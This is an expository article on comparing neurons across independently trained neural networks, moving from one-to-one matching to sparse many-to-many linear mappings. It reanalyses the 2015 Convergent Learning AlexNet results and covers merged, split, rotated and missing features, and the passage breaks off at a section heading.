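# Sparse many-to-many mappings between the neurons of two neural networks

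## Why one-to-one matching leaves neurons unmatched

Researchers use sparse many-to-many mappings, each relating a few neurons in one neural network to a few in another, to find out whether networks that learned the same task separately hold the same information, and how each network divides that information among its neurons. A simpler method, and the obvious one to try first, is to pair every neuron in one network with a single neuron in the other. This works well for some neurons but badly for many, which led researchers to develop the more flexible mappings.

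A neural network computes in layers, and each neuron in a layer outputs a number for a given input. (In a convolutional network, which slides the same filters across an image, "neuron" here means one filter's channel, with one number per image position.) Training starts from random weights, and this random starting point is called the seed. Nothing in training fixes the order of the neurons. If two neurons in a layer swap positions and their incoming and outgoing weights move with them, the network still computes exactly the same function. So there is no reason to expect neuron 5 in one network to correspond to neuron 5 in another that started from a different seed. In *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, Truong and Phan (2026) describe such networks as having no common reference frame for neuron indices. Neurons therefore have to be matched by behaviour, by running both networks on the same inputs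 and finding which neurons respond alike.

### The basic quantities, on four pictures

The raw material is the activation vector, the list of one neuron's outputs over a fixed set of inputs. Suppose two tiny networks, A and B, with two neurons each, look at four pictures:

| Neuron | Face turned left | Face turned right | Car | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 (network A) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a2 (network A) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
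| b1 (network B) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b2 (network B) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The correlation between two neurons measures how closely their activation vectors rise and fall together. It is the average product of the vectors' corresponding entries, after subtracting each vector's mean, divided by both standard deviations. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no linear relation, whatever the scale of either neuron. Here a1 and a2 each correlate with b1 at about 0.58 and with b2 at about −0.33.

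A one-to-one matching pairs each neuron of A with a different neuron of B, usually to maximize the sum of the correlations. Only one of the two face neurons in A can be matched to b1, so the other is matched to the car neuron, the only one left, with a correlation of −0.33. In a semi-matching, each neuron of A is matched to its most correlated counterpart in B, and several may share the same one, so a1 and a2 are both matched to b1. The sum of the correlations is therefore never lower than in a one-to-one matching. For two layers of equal size, the score in *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) is the average correlation after the best one-to-one matching. Much of the later work uses that score.

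In the table, b1 is exactly a1 + a2, but neither kind of matching detects this. Linear prediction can, because it estimates one neuron's activation vector as a weighted sum of other neurons' vectors. Explained variance (R²) measures the accuracy of the estimate. It is 1 minus the ratio of the squared prediction error to the squared deviation of the target from its mean. With a single predictor, R² is the correlation squared, so a1 alone explains a third of the variance of b1. With a1 and a2 together, R² is 1.

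The span of a set of activation vectors is the set of all their weighted sums. The vector b1 is a weighted sum of a1 and a2, so it lies in their span. But a1 does not lie in the span of b1, because no multiple of b1 equals a1. Neuron b1 in network B detects faces, but its activation does not indicate which way a face is turned.

### Four networks with the same accuracy

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) made this comparison on real networks in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four copies of a slightly modified AlexNet on the ImageNet photograph collection. AlexNet is an image classifier from 2012 with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) and three fully connected ones. The original version divided some of its connections between two graphics processors. Li and colleagues removed that division so that any grouping among the neurons would have to come from training. The four copies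 differed only in their random seeds, and their top-1 accuracies (the share of validation images for which the network's top-ranked label is correct) were nearly the same, ranging from 58.65% to 58.84%.

The team then recorded activations over the whole validation set, including every spatial position in the convolutional layers (55 by 55 in conv1 and 13 by 13 in the last three). They correlated each neuron with every neuron in the same layer of another network. Correlation was suitable because average activations within a layer differed by a factor of ten to a hundred, and the neurons with the largest activations would have dominated a measure sensitive to scale.

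Matching succeeded for many neurons. The best conv1 pairs had correlations close to 1, and their filters looked nearly identical. But the worst pairs in that layer had correlations of about 0.3, and deeper layers matched much less well. The table gives the share of neurons in one network that had no match with a correlation above 0.5 in another, with approximate counts calculated from the layer sizes.

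| Layer | Neurons | Share with no match above 0.5 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 16 |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 95 |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 242 |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 353 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 192 |

A correlation of 0.5 is not a demanding standard, since the matched neuron then accounts for only a quarter of the variance. Even so, more than nine in ten conv4 neurons had no match that good. The choice of correlation as the measure does not seem to explain this. When Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which also detects non-linear dependence, the results were much the same, and seven of the eight best conv1 pairs stayed the same.

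Li and colleagues noticed that where the two kinds of matching disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a far worse match than the semi-matching partner. They guessed that the networks might use different numbers of neurons to represent the same subspace. For example, one network might cover a subspace of human faces with six filters and the other with five. One-to-one matching would then pair five of the six filters well and leave the sixth with an almost unrelated partner. The face example is hypothetical, but a clustering of the correlations in the paper's supplement found a similar case, in which one network had four neurons for green objects and the other had three.

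Unequal numbers of similar filters can explain only why one-to-one matching does worse than semi-matching. A semi-matching can use the same filter more than once, so the sixth face filter would still have a good match if any single filter in the other network resembled it. If a neuron's match is poor even in the semi-matching, the other network either lacks the feature or represents it without a dedicated neuron, and pairwise correlations cannot distinguish these cases.

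Two neurons can correlate weakly even when they share a feature. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculated the correlation for a simple case in which features are uncorrelated and equally strong. If a neuron in one network carries a single feature, and a neuron in the other carries an equal mixture of n features including that one, their correlation is 1/√n. This is 0.58 for a mixture of three features and 0.5 for a mixture of four, so with five features the pair counts as unmatched by the standard of the 2015 table. The correlation can also be low when both networks mix features equally but group them differently. If one network pairs features (1,2), (3,4) and so on, while the other pairs (2,3), (4,5) and so on, each neuron shares one of its two features with its best partner, and their correlation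 is 0.5.

To check that training produces such differences, the same group trained pairs of small networks from different seeds to compress 64 artificial features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. They then compared how the two networks in each pair assigned features to neurons, using only the features that both represented well. Almost no neuron's assignment correlated above 0.5 with that of its best match in the other network. Missing features cannot explain this, because the comparison included only features present in both networks. It is still an inference that the same thing happens in image classifiers, where nobody has a list of the true features.

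### Three restrictions on one matrix

All of these comparisons fit into one equation. Put the activation vectors of network A side by side as the columns of a matrix $A$, with one row per input, and do the same for network B. Centre each neuron and bring it to a common scale. Then look for a matrix of weights $W$ such that

$$B \approx A W.$$

Column $j$ of $W$ holds the weights that predict neuron $j$ of network B. The methods differ in what they allow $W$ to be.

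- If $W$ is a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere, the equation describes a one-to-one matching.
- If $W$ is sparse, each column has only a few nonzero entries. The neurons that receive those entries form the support of the prediction. For b1 in the toy example, the support is a1 and a2.
- If $W$ is dense, every neuron of A may contribute to every neuron of B.

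A semi-matching is less restrictive than a permutation but more restrictive than a general sparse matrix. If each neuron of B has one counterpart in A, every column has one nonzero entry, but a row may have several.

Li and colleagues described one-to-one matching in this way and asked what a looser $W$ would gain. A looser $W$ can never fit worse on the data used to fit it, so the gain has to appear on held-out inputs too. A dense $W$ with a high R² shows that the information is present in network A, but it may give a single neuron weights on hundreds of others, which makes it impossible to tell which neurons correspond. A permutation identifies exactly which neurons correspond but cannot represent a sum such as b1 = a1 + a2. A sparse $W$ can represent such sums with few enough nonzero weights to inspect. Li and colleagues obtained theirs with an L1 penalty, which penalizes the absolute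 size of the weights. Other researchers use no penalty and instead search for a subset of neurons in each network such that the two subsets span the same subspace.

### Neuron matching since 2015

The AlexNet percentages are dated, and one-to-one matching works better, though still unevenly, in better-performing networks. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) compared copies of four ImageNet classifiers (ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19) trained from different random seeds. The average correlation after matching was between 0.72 and 0.80 in each network's best layer and between 0.20 and 0.29 in its worst, and it generally fell from early layers to late ones. These are averages taken only at the centre position of each channel, so they do not replace the individual figures in the 2015 table.

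Kapoor and colleagues also fitted a $W$ restricted to rotations and reflections, and an unrestricted one. The rotation did nearly as well as the unrestricted matrix, and both beat the permutation, so one-to-one matching misses much of the structure the networks share. The pairs it does find are not accidental, though. When they applied a random rotation to one network's activations, which preserves all the linear information but scrambles the individual neurons, the matching score almost always dropped. In the best VGG19 layer, it fell from 0.799 to 0.562. If the networks had settled on arbitrary axes, the rotation would not have lowered the score.

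*Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (Kapoor, Williams and Khosla, 2026) drops the requirement that every neuron have a partner and matches only a chosen fraction of the two populations. In one simulation, the reference population had 100 neurons. One candidate contained counterparts for all 100 plus 60 neurons of pure noise, and a second contained counterparts for only 80. Forced matching wrongly ranked the second candidate higher, 0.415 to 0.339, because it had to pair the noise neurons too. Partial matching correctly ranked the first higher, 0.715 to 0.645.

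The team then generated the synthetic images that most excite individual neurons in two ResNet-18 networks trained from different seeds. The images were nearly identical for pairs in the best-matched tenth and clearly different for pairs in the worst-matched tenth. Poorly matched neurons therefore do detect different things individually, but a few of them together might still reproduce their counterpart in the other network.

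Language models show a similar division. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) cites work by Gurnee and colleagues from 2024 that found neurons with consistent meanings across independently trained GPT-2 models. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended the search to language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. The number of pairs in which each neuron is the other's most correlated counterpart grew with the number of neurons raised to a power of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with fifty times the neurons has only about ten times the matched pairs, so the share of neurons that are matched falls to about a fifth. They compared model families such as Pythia and OPT, which differ in much more than the seed, so two seeds of one model might well have more matched neurons.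 The matched neurons also became more selective with scale, while the others remained mixtures, as one would expect from the 1/√n argument.

There are early theoretical results on when each form of $W$ should appear. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, study classifiers whose data come from a set of hidden variables. With enough neurons, the best network recovers the variables that matter for the labels, but only up to an arbitrary linear mixture, so mapping between two such networks would generally require a dense $W$. In one version of the set-up, the network has exactly as many neurons as variables, activations are non-negative, and there is pressure to keep them small. Each neuron then carries a single variable, and a permutation with some rescaling is enough. With too few neurons, the best solution is generally not linear in the variables, so there may be no $W$ that fits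 well.

Many networks pass each neuron's value through a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and so puts a kink in the response that no invertible linear map can remove. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) consider two networks that match linearly both before and after the ReLU. They prove that a neuron in one network has an exact counterpart in the other, up to scale, if its value before the ReLU is sometimes positive and sometimes negative on the task and the next layer uses its output. Li and colleagues suspected that some groups of neurons span the same subspace in both networks but along different axes. This could happen only among neurons that don't meet those conditions, or in networks that match only approximately.

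The theorem guarantees that the matched share of a layer's neurons is at least the number the task requires divided by the number the layer has. If a task needs 100 neurons and the layer has 400, the guarantee covers a quarter of the layer's neurons. Linear fits between trained networks almost always have some error, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove that when this error is small, many of the neurons in use must still align approximately one-to-one.

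## How split, merged, rotated and missing features appear in a fit

A poor match between two trained networks can have several causes, and we can easily calculate the effect of each using made-up features. We use two features, f1 and f2, that vary independently across the inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1. We build the neurons of networks A and B from them in different ways, then predict each network's neurons as weighted sums of the other's.

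| Case | Neurons of A | Neurons of B | Best correlation (ignoring sign) | R² for A's neurons, from B | R² for B's neurons, from A | Weights per neuron: A from B / B from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same neurons | f1, f2 | f1, f2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Merged in A, split in B | f1 + f2 | f1, f2 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.5 each | 2 / 1 |
| Rotated | (f1 + f2)/√2, (f1 − f2)/√2 | f1, f2 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 2 / 2 |
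| Duplicated in B | f1 | f1, f1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Missing | f1 | f2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none helps |

**Merged or split.** Suppose network A has one neuron, a = f1 + f2, and network B has two, b1 = f1 and b2 = f2, where f1 and f2 are uncorrelated and have unit variance. Then a has variance 2 and covariance 1 with b1, so their correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Adding b1 and b2 gives a exactly, but the best linear prediction of b1 from a is a/2. Its error, (f1 − f2)/2, has variance 0.5, so R² is 0.5, and the same is true for b2. If a is the sum of k such features with equal weights, R² for each is 1/k. If the weights differ, R² for each feature is its squared weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, so a neuron 2f1 + f2 predicts f1 with an R² of 0.8 and f2 with an R² of 0.2.

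The same fit can describe a merge or a split, depending on what one counts as a feature. If f1 is wheels and f2 is faces, A has merged two features. If f1 and f2 are two kinds of wheel, it is more natural to say that B has split one.

In the **rotated** case, both networks cover the same plane, but their neurons point in different directions within it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 45° rotation to show that neurons can respond to several features even when the features' directions stay at right angles and no information is lost.

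When two neurons are rotated together, their best correlation with the original neurons is lowest at 45°. At a random angle it averages 0.90, which is high enough to look like a decent one-to-one match. Gurnee and colleagues used a baseline for this in their search for universal neurons in GPT-2. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), they took a neuron's highest correlation with the neurons of a model trained from another seed and subtracted its highest correlation with randomly rotated versions of those neurons. This baseline may itself grow with model size, so a smaller share of universal neurons in a larger model doesn't necessarily mean that fewer neurons have counterparts.

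When A's neuron is **duplicated** exactly in the other network, either copy predicts it perfectly, and so does any mixture of the two whose weights add up to 1. The R² values are therefore well defined, but the weights are not, even with an L1 penalty.

When a feature is **missing** from the other network, R² on new inputs is 0 however many neurons the fit may use. On the inputs used for fitting, 100 unrelated neurons would explain about 10% of the variance across 1,000 inputs by chance.

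One-to-one matching fails to separate several of these cases. It gives merged and rotated neurons the same score of 0.71. In the merged case b2 is left over, and in the duplicated case the second copy is, so in layers of equal size they look just like neurons whose feature is missing. A semi-matching avoids this for duplicates. The mutual-best-match rule of Dravid and colleagues filters out asymmetric and noisy matches, but it also discards the second copy of a duplicate and one half of a split.

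### Why the fit has to run in both directions

Predicting A from B gives an R² of 1 with two weights in both the merged and rotated cases. The cases differ only when predicting B from A, where R² is 0.5 for the merge and 1 for the rotation. The two-direction test therefore fits every neuron of each network from the other network and compares the R² values on held-out inputs, along with the supports.

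Each direction needs its own fit, because the weights from one direction do not show how well the other direction fits. In the merged case, with all neurons on a common scale, the weight between each part and the merged neuron is 0.71 in both directions. The two weight matrices are transposes of each other, yet R² is 1 when the parts predict the merged neuron and 0.5 when the merged neuron predicts each part. This matters for the clustering that Li and colleagues built on their sparse fits, because they fitted the map from the first network to the second and used its transpose for the return direction. They noted that a separately fitted return map could be used instead.

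A perfect linear fit in one direction barely constrains the fit in the other. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, measured both directions using two known variables in place of one network's neurons. They passed the variables through 256 fixed random waves and then through a small ReLU network with 1,024 output features. A linear fit recovered the two variables from the trained features with an R² of 1.000, with or without weight decay (a penalty on large weights). In the return direction, the variables predicted the features with an R² of 0.99 with weight decay and 0.78 without. A sufficiently wide untrained random network also allowed nearly perfect recovery of the variables, but its return R² was only about 0.2.

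Part of the gap is a matter of counting. Kutluozen and colleagues prove a ceiling on the pooled R², which is the total explained variance of a group divided by its total variance. If the predictors have r independent dimensions, then

$$R^2 \le \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_r}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d},$$

where the λ's are the variances of the target group along its d principal components (uncorrelated directions, ordered from most to least variance). In the merged case, one neuron has to predict two uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, so the ceiling is 0.5, and a reaches it. But a neuron that simply copies f1 would also reach it, with an R² of 1 for b1 and 0 for b2. The pooled score therefore cannot distinguish a merged feature from a missing one, whereas the individual scores can.

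A nonlinear relation can also produce the same scores as a merged or missing feature, as in an example from *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026). Let X be a normally distributed variable with variance 1. One layer has the activations X and 0, and the next has X and M(X² − 1), where M is any constant. The second layer predicts the first perfectly. When the first layer predicts the second, the pooled R² is 1/(1 + 2M²), because no multiple of X reproduces its square. With M = 1/√2 this is 0.5, the same as for the merged pair, although nothing has merged. The individual scores are 1 and 0, which rules out an equal merge but not a missing feature, even though X fully determines the second layer's second neuron.

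Neuroscientists have used the two-direction test more than people comparing seeds have. *Reverse Predictivity* compares image models with recordings from the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognizing objects. Models that explained about half of the variance in the recorded neurons often contained units that the recordings could not predict. Between two monkeys, prediction worked about equally well in both directions, which suggests that the asymmetry between models and brains does not come from the recording method alone.

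Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, reduced the gap by training a model with a penalty that concentrated the variance of one layer in fewer directions. The share of the model's variance that could be predicted from the recordings rose from 12% to 29%, while prediction of the recordings from the model became modestly worse. The ceiling above probably explains some of that gain, since a layer that varies in fewer directions is easier to predict from a limited set of neurons.

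Kostousov and colleagues corrected their scores for noise between repeated recordings. This correction is unnecessary for two networks run without random components, because the same input always gives the same activations. They also combined the explained variances in the two directions, $R_{1}$ and $R_{2}$, into a harmonic mean, $2R_{1}R_{2}/(R_{1}+R_{2})$. This mean is 0.67 for the merged case, the same as when both directions reach 0.67. It is useful for ranking models, but it hides the asymmetry needed to identify a merge.

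### What happens when features co-occur

Real features are rarely independent. Suppose f1 and f2 have a correlation of ρ. In the merged case, each part's R² from a becomes

$$R^2 = \frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

When f1 and f2 have a correlation of ρ = 0.8, a neuron a that merges them predicts either one with an R² of 0.9, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.95. A merge of features that usually appear together can therefore look almost like a one-to-one match. A missing feature is also harder to spot. If A has only f1, it still predicts f2 with an R² of ρ², or 0.64 in this example. The rotated case keeps an R² of 1 in both directions, because the features still span the same plane unless they are perfectly correlated.

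Features that exclude each other have the opposite effect. In the four-picture example of the previous section, the neurons for left-turned and right-turned faces never responded together, and their correlation was −1/3. The formula then gives an R² of 1/3, which matches the share of each neuron's variance that the face neuron b1 explained. Splits into mutually exclusive variants should therefore show a larger asymmetry than the 0.5 in the table.

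The fit depends on correlation, but correlation may not be what makes features merge or split. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that in sparse autoencoders (small networks that rewrite activations as weighted sums of a few learned directions), splitting depends on how often two features are active together. Uncorrelated features can still often be active together. If two features are independent and each is active on 70% of inputs, both are active on 49% of them.

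In some cases, no linear fit can tell noisy duplicates of one feature from a merge of co-occurring features. Suppose B has two imperfect copies of f1, each with its own additional activity of variance 0.25 that appears nowhere else. Each copy then correlates with A's neuron at 0.89 and with the other copy at 0.8. Suppose instead that A's neuron merges two features that have a correlation of 0.8 and separate neurons in B, and that it has additional activity of its own with variance 0.45. All three correlations are the same as before, and so are the R² values. In both cases, R² is 0.89 when predicting A's neuron from both B neurons and 0.8 when predicting either B neuron from A's. Distinguishing the two cases takes other evidence, such as inputs on which only one of the two features is present.

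### The same features with a low R² both ways

Unlike in the previous examples, neither network may have enough neurons to keep the features apart. For example, A could have the neurons f1 + f2 and f3 + f4, while B has f2 + f3 and f4 + f1. These are the shifted groups of Longon and colleagues, whose best pairs correlate at 0.5. Allowing two weights per neuron raises R² from 0.25 to its maximum of 0.5 in both directions. Each network therefore appears to lack half of what the other has, even though both respond to all four features.

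In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) derived the R² for predicting one network's neurons from another's when both mix the same features with different weights. A layer in superposition represents more features than it has neurons. For unrelated random mixtures, R² is on average the number of neurons in the predicting network divided by the number of features. With 100 neurons and 400 features, it is about 0.25, even though both networks represent the same features. In a simulation with trained networks, the researchers recovered the features from one network with a nonlinear decoder, then predicted the other network's neurons from those features. R² stayed near 1 unless the layer was too narrow for the decoder to work.

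Shi and colleagues give the smallest example of why a nonlinear decoder can help. A neuron carries f1 − f2, where each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A linear decoder predicts either feature with an R² of 0.5, whatever the value of p. A ReLU decoder can do better because a positive value means that f1 is present and a negative value means that f2 is. It is wrong only when both are present, so its R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), or 0.89 when each feature is active on a tenth of inputs. If the neuron carried f1 + f2 instead, a value of 1 could mean either feature, and no decoder would do better than 0.5. A linear fit therefore gives both neurons the same score, even though f1 − f2 keeps nearly all the information about rare features.

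### Cases in trained networks

Modular addition gives clear examples because researchers can directly see what the neurons compute. The task is to add two whole numbers and keep the remainder after division by a fixed number, as on a clock. Before the ReLU, a typical neuron's value is a wave in the first number plus a wave of the same frequency in the second.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) covers 151 networks trained with different seeds. Most relied on three to five key frequencies, which were spread roughly evenly over all the possible values across the networks. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the full set of inputs, so if one network uses a frequency that another does not, R² before the ReLU is essentially 0. The feature is missing from the second network, even though both learned the same task. Missing features could be common. If there were 50 possible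 frequencies and each network picked four at random, about 71% of pairs would share none.

Networks that share a frequency can still divide it differently among their neurons. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) shows a cluster of 14 neurons that all have frequency 21 but differ in phase (how far each wave is shifted). A shifted wave is a weighted sum of a sine and a cosine, so with one such pair for each of the two input numbers, the 14 neurons span at most four dimensions before the ReLU. A second network might cover the same dimensions with ten neurons at other phases. Each group would then predict the other perfectly with no more than four weights per neuron, but one-to-one matching would leave four of the 14 neurons unmatched.

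Some networks learn every frequency. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) trained two-layer networks on all input pairs. Each neuron settled on one frequency, and the neurons were divided almost equally among all the frequencies, with their phases also spread evenly. Two such networks trained from different seeds would differ mainly by rotation.

Rotation is expected when nothing in a network favours individual neurons. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves this for linear autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct their input without any nonlinearity. All the best solutions for a given sample share one subspace, and the training procedure determines the basis within it. In simulations by Zhou and Klindt, each variable got its own neuron only when the variables were sparse and non-negative and the network had a ReLU output, as their theory predicted.

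A network needs spare neurons to duplicate a feature. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found that when a toy network has more neurons than features, giving each feature one or more neurons of its own is a natural solution. The number of copies can differ between networks trained from different seeds. In image classifiers, the unequal groups of green-object neurons that Li and colleagues found may reflect different numbers of copies or an unequal split.

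*What Causes Polysemanticity?* shows, in theory and experiments, that unrelated features can merge into one neuron by accident even when there are enough neurons for all of them. At random initialization, one neuron may be the best aligned with two features, and training then strengthens both connections. Regularization and noise in the neurons can each cause this merging.

If each feature goes to the neuron best aligned with it at the start of training, two given features share a neuron by chance with probability 1/m in a layer of m neurons. On average, n features therefore give n(n − 1)/(2m) pairs that share a neuron. With 256 features and 4,096 neurons, that is about eight pairs, even though there are 16 neurons per feature. Training may separate some of these pairs, particularly if the two features often occur together and the shared neuron causes errors.

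Since 256 features form 32,640 possible pairs, two seeds would seldom merge the same pair. An accidental merge in one network should therefore usually correspond to two separate neurons in the other, giving the pattern in the table, with an R² of 1 in one direction and about 0.5 in the other. Merging forced by a shortage of neurons affects both networks, so it tends to lower R² in both directions.

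## Predicting a neuron from a few neurons of the other network

After one-to-one matching left many AlexNet neurons without a counterpart, Li and colleagues fitted a sparse $W$ between the same layers of two of their networks. Their "mapping layer" is a single linear layer trained to predict Net2's activations from Net1's. An L1 penalty on its weights makes the fit a lasso regression, a standard method for choosing a few predictors out of many.

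### How the mapping layer works

For each convolutional layer, the procedure has five steps.

1. Run both networks on the same images and record the activations after the ReLU.
2. Shift each neuron's activations to mean 0 and rescale them to a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N}$, where N is the number of values the layer produces for one image. In conv1, N is 55 × 55 × 96, or 290,400.
3. Predict each Net2 neuron at each image position as a weighted sum of the Net1 neurons at that position, with the same weights everywhere. This is a 1×1 convolution, and its weights form a square matrix, 96 by 96 in conv1 and 384 by 384 in conv3.
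4. Train the weights by gradient descent to minimize the squared prediction error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights.
5. Repeat with λ at 0 and at each power of ten from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹.

The rescaling keeps the most active neurons from dominating the error. The factor $1/\sqrt{N}$ also gives each image's activation vector a length of about 1 in every layer, so Li and colleagues could use one learning rate for all layers and roughly compare errors between them.

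The 1×1 convolution only combines activations at the same position, so it may predict a neuron badly when the two networks detect the same feature at slightly different positions. For example, Net2 might detect an edge slightly to the left of where Net1 detects it.

The L1 penalty produces zeros because it pushes a weight toward zero equally hard however small the weight gets. A penalty on squared weights pushes less as a weight approaches zero, so it leaves many weights small but nonzero. Under the L1 penalty, a neuron gets a nonzero weight only if moving the weight away from zero would reduce the error faster than it increases the penalty, which grows at a fixed rate.

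### The errors and the chosen models

Li and colleagues reported the average prediction error after 4,500 training steps. The values for λ = 10⁻⁵, omitted here, are close to those for λ = 0.

| Layer | λ = 0 | λ = 10⁻⁴ | λ = 10⁻³ | λ = 10⁻² | λ = 10⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.172 | 0.484 | 0.517 |
| conv2 | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.392 | 0.518 | 0.514 |
| conv3 | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.462 | 0.497 | 0.496 |
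| conv4 | 0.478 | 0.423 | 0.477 | 0.489 | 0.488 |
| conv5 | 0.484 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.477 |

In conv1, the error at λ = 10⁻³ is almost the same as with no penalty, although most of the weights are zero. Li and colleagues analysed this layer more closely at a somewhat stronger penalty of 10^−2.6 (about 0.0025), which raised the error to 0.235 and left each Net2 neuron with 4.7 inputs on average. For conv2 they chose λ = 10⁻³, which left an average of 2.5 inputs. They did not analyse the mapping layers for conv3 to conv5 further because the errors there were high even without a penalty. They said they did not fully understand why.

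Gradient descent rarely brings a weight to exactly zero, so these input counts depend on a cutoff. In the notebook that Li and colleagues released with the paper, the plot for one conv1 neuron marks inputs whose weight is more than 100 times the median. Three inputs pass, with weights of 0.352, 0.265 and 0.008, but the third contributes almost nothing. If the averages of 4.7 and 2.5 were computed with a similar cutoff, they also count some inputs that contribute very little.

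### Local and distributed codes

Li and colleagues used these fits to address an old question about neural networks, which is whether single neurons or patterns across many neurons carry the information. They distinguished three possibilities:

- In a **local** code, single neurons carry the features. Different networks then learn the same neurons, and one-to-one matching succeeds.
- In a **slightly distributed** code, a few neurons together carry a few features. One-to-one matching fails for these neurons, but a sparse prediction succeeds.
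- In a **fully distributed** code, each neuron is just one of many axes for a large subspace. Predicting it takes a dense $W$.

They concluded that the first two layers of their networks mix local and slightly distributed codes. This argument assumes that a sparse $W$ predicts the neurons well and that a dense one would predict them no better. To check either claim, we need to know how good an error of 0.17 or 0.39 is.

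### What an error of 0.5 means

Under the strongest penalties, the error levels off near 0.5 in every layer, which is consistent with the mapping predicting zero for every neuron. The targets for one image have a squared length of about 1, so a mapping layer whose weights are all zero has a squared error of about 1, which a factor of one half in the loss would reduce to 0.5.

This is likely because Li and colleagues trained their networks in Caffe, a deep-learning library, and their notebook loads the mapping layers from Caffe files. According to the documentation for Caffe's *Euclidean Loss Layer*, the library's standard squared-error loss includes this factor, dividing the sum of squared differences by twice the number of examples. The mapping layer's configuration would confirm whether this is right, but the notebook does not include it.

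The penalty gives a separate check. If the loss had no factor of one half, a small weight w at λ = 0.1 in conv1 would add 0.1w to the penalty and reduce the error by at most 2w/96, or about 0.02w, because each neuron accounts for only 1/96 of the total. The best weights would then all be zero and the error would be close to 1, but the reported error is 0.517.

With the factor of one half, the average R² over the neurons of a layer is

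$$R^2 = 1 - 2E,$$

where E is the error in the table. For conv1, R² is about 0.66 without a penalty and 0.53 for the chosen sparse model. For conv2, it is 0.26 without a penalty and only 0.22 for the sparse model. In conv4 and conv5, the fits without a penalty explain less than 5% of the variance. These conversions are rough, since the errors at λ = 0.1 range from 0.477 to 0.517 instead of all being 0.5. If we take each layer's own value as the cost of predicting nothing, R² without a penalty rises slightly to 0.67 in conv1 and falls just below zero in conv5.

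The 2.5 inputs per neuron in conv2 explain only about a fifth of the variance. Li and colleagues were right that the sparse fit in conv2 is nearly as accurate as their dense one, but both fits are poor.

### How strict the penalty was

The same scaling determines which neurons the penalty can select. The error is an average over the s neurons of a layer, while the penalty is a sum over all of them. For each predicted neuron, the effective penalty is therefore λs. Put all neurons on a common scale, and suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated with each other. The best weight for an input that has correlation ρ with the target is then

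$$w = \operatorname{sign}(\rho)\,\max(|\rho| - \lambda s,\ 0).$$

An input whose correlation is below λs gets a weight of zero, and every other weight shrinks by λs. When inputs are correlated with each other, the formula for the weights is more complicated, but all the weights are still zero if no input has a correlation above λs.

At λ = 10⁻², this threshold is 0.96 in conv1 and at least 2.56 in the other layers, which no correlation can reach. This matches the table, where lowering λ from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻² reduces the error only in conv1, by 0.033.

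Li and colleagues expected their rescaling to make a given λ about equally strict in all layers, but its strictness per neuron still varies. At λ = 10⁻³, the threshold is about 0.10 in conv1 and 0.38 in conv3. The two models they chose happen to have similar thresholds, 0.24 in conv1 and 0.26 in conv2. The conv2 model therefore has fewer inputs because correlations between the networks are weaker in that layer, so fewer inputs pass the threshold. The smaller number doesn't mean that conv2 neurons correspond more simply.

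The shrinkage also lowers the R² of a sparse fit below what the same input neurons could achieve. In the merged case from the previous section, two neurons with weights of 0.71 predict the merged neuron perfectly. A threshold of 0.24 reduces each weight to 0.47 and R² to 0.88. Part of the drop from 0.66 to 0.53 in conv1 must come from this shrinkage, though the published numbers do not show how much.

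A more serious problem for the interpretation of conv2 is that such a fit can miss a fully distributed code. If a neuron is an equal mixture of 18 uncorrelated inputs, each input has a correlation of only 0.236 with it, so none is selected at a threshold of 0.24. The neuron would count as having zero inputs and would lower the average number of inputs. A layer with many such neurons would have few inputs per neuron and a high error, as conv2 does.

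The evidence from conv1 is better. At λ = 10⁻³, an equal mixture of all 96 inputs would just pass the threshold, but shrinkage would cut its R² from 1 to about 0.12. The measured R² stayed at 0.66 after rounding, which could not have happened if the layer consisted mostly of such broad mixtures. Li and colleagues' conclusion is therefore well supported for the two-thirds of the variance in conv1 that a linear fit explains. The remaining third could come from features that Net1 lacks, or from features that no weighted sum at a single position can recover.

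An average also doesn't show how the neurons differ. A mean of 4.7 inputs could come from a layer where nearly every neuron needs about five, or from one where most need one or two and some need twenty. Only the second layer would clearly mix local and more distributed codes. Distinguishing the two cases requires the R² and number of inputs for each neuron.

### Why the deeper layers failed

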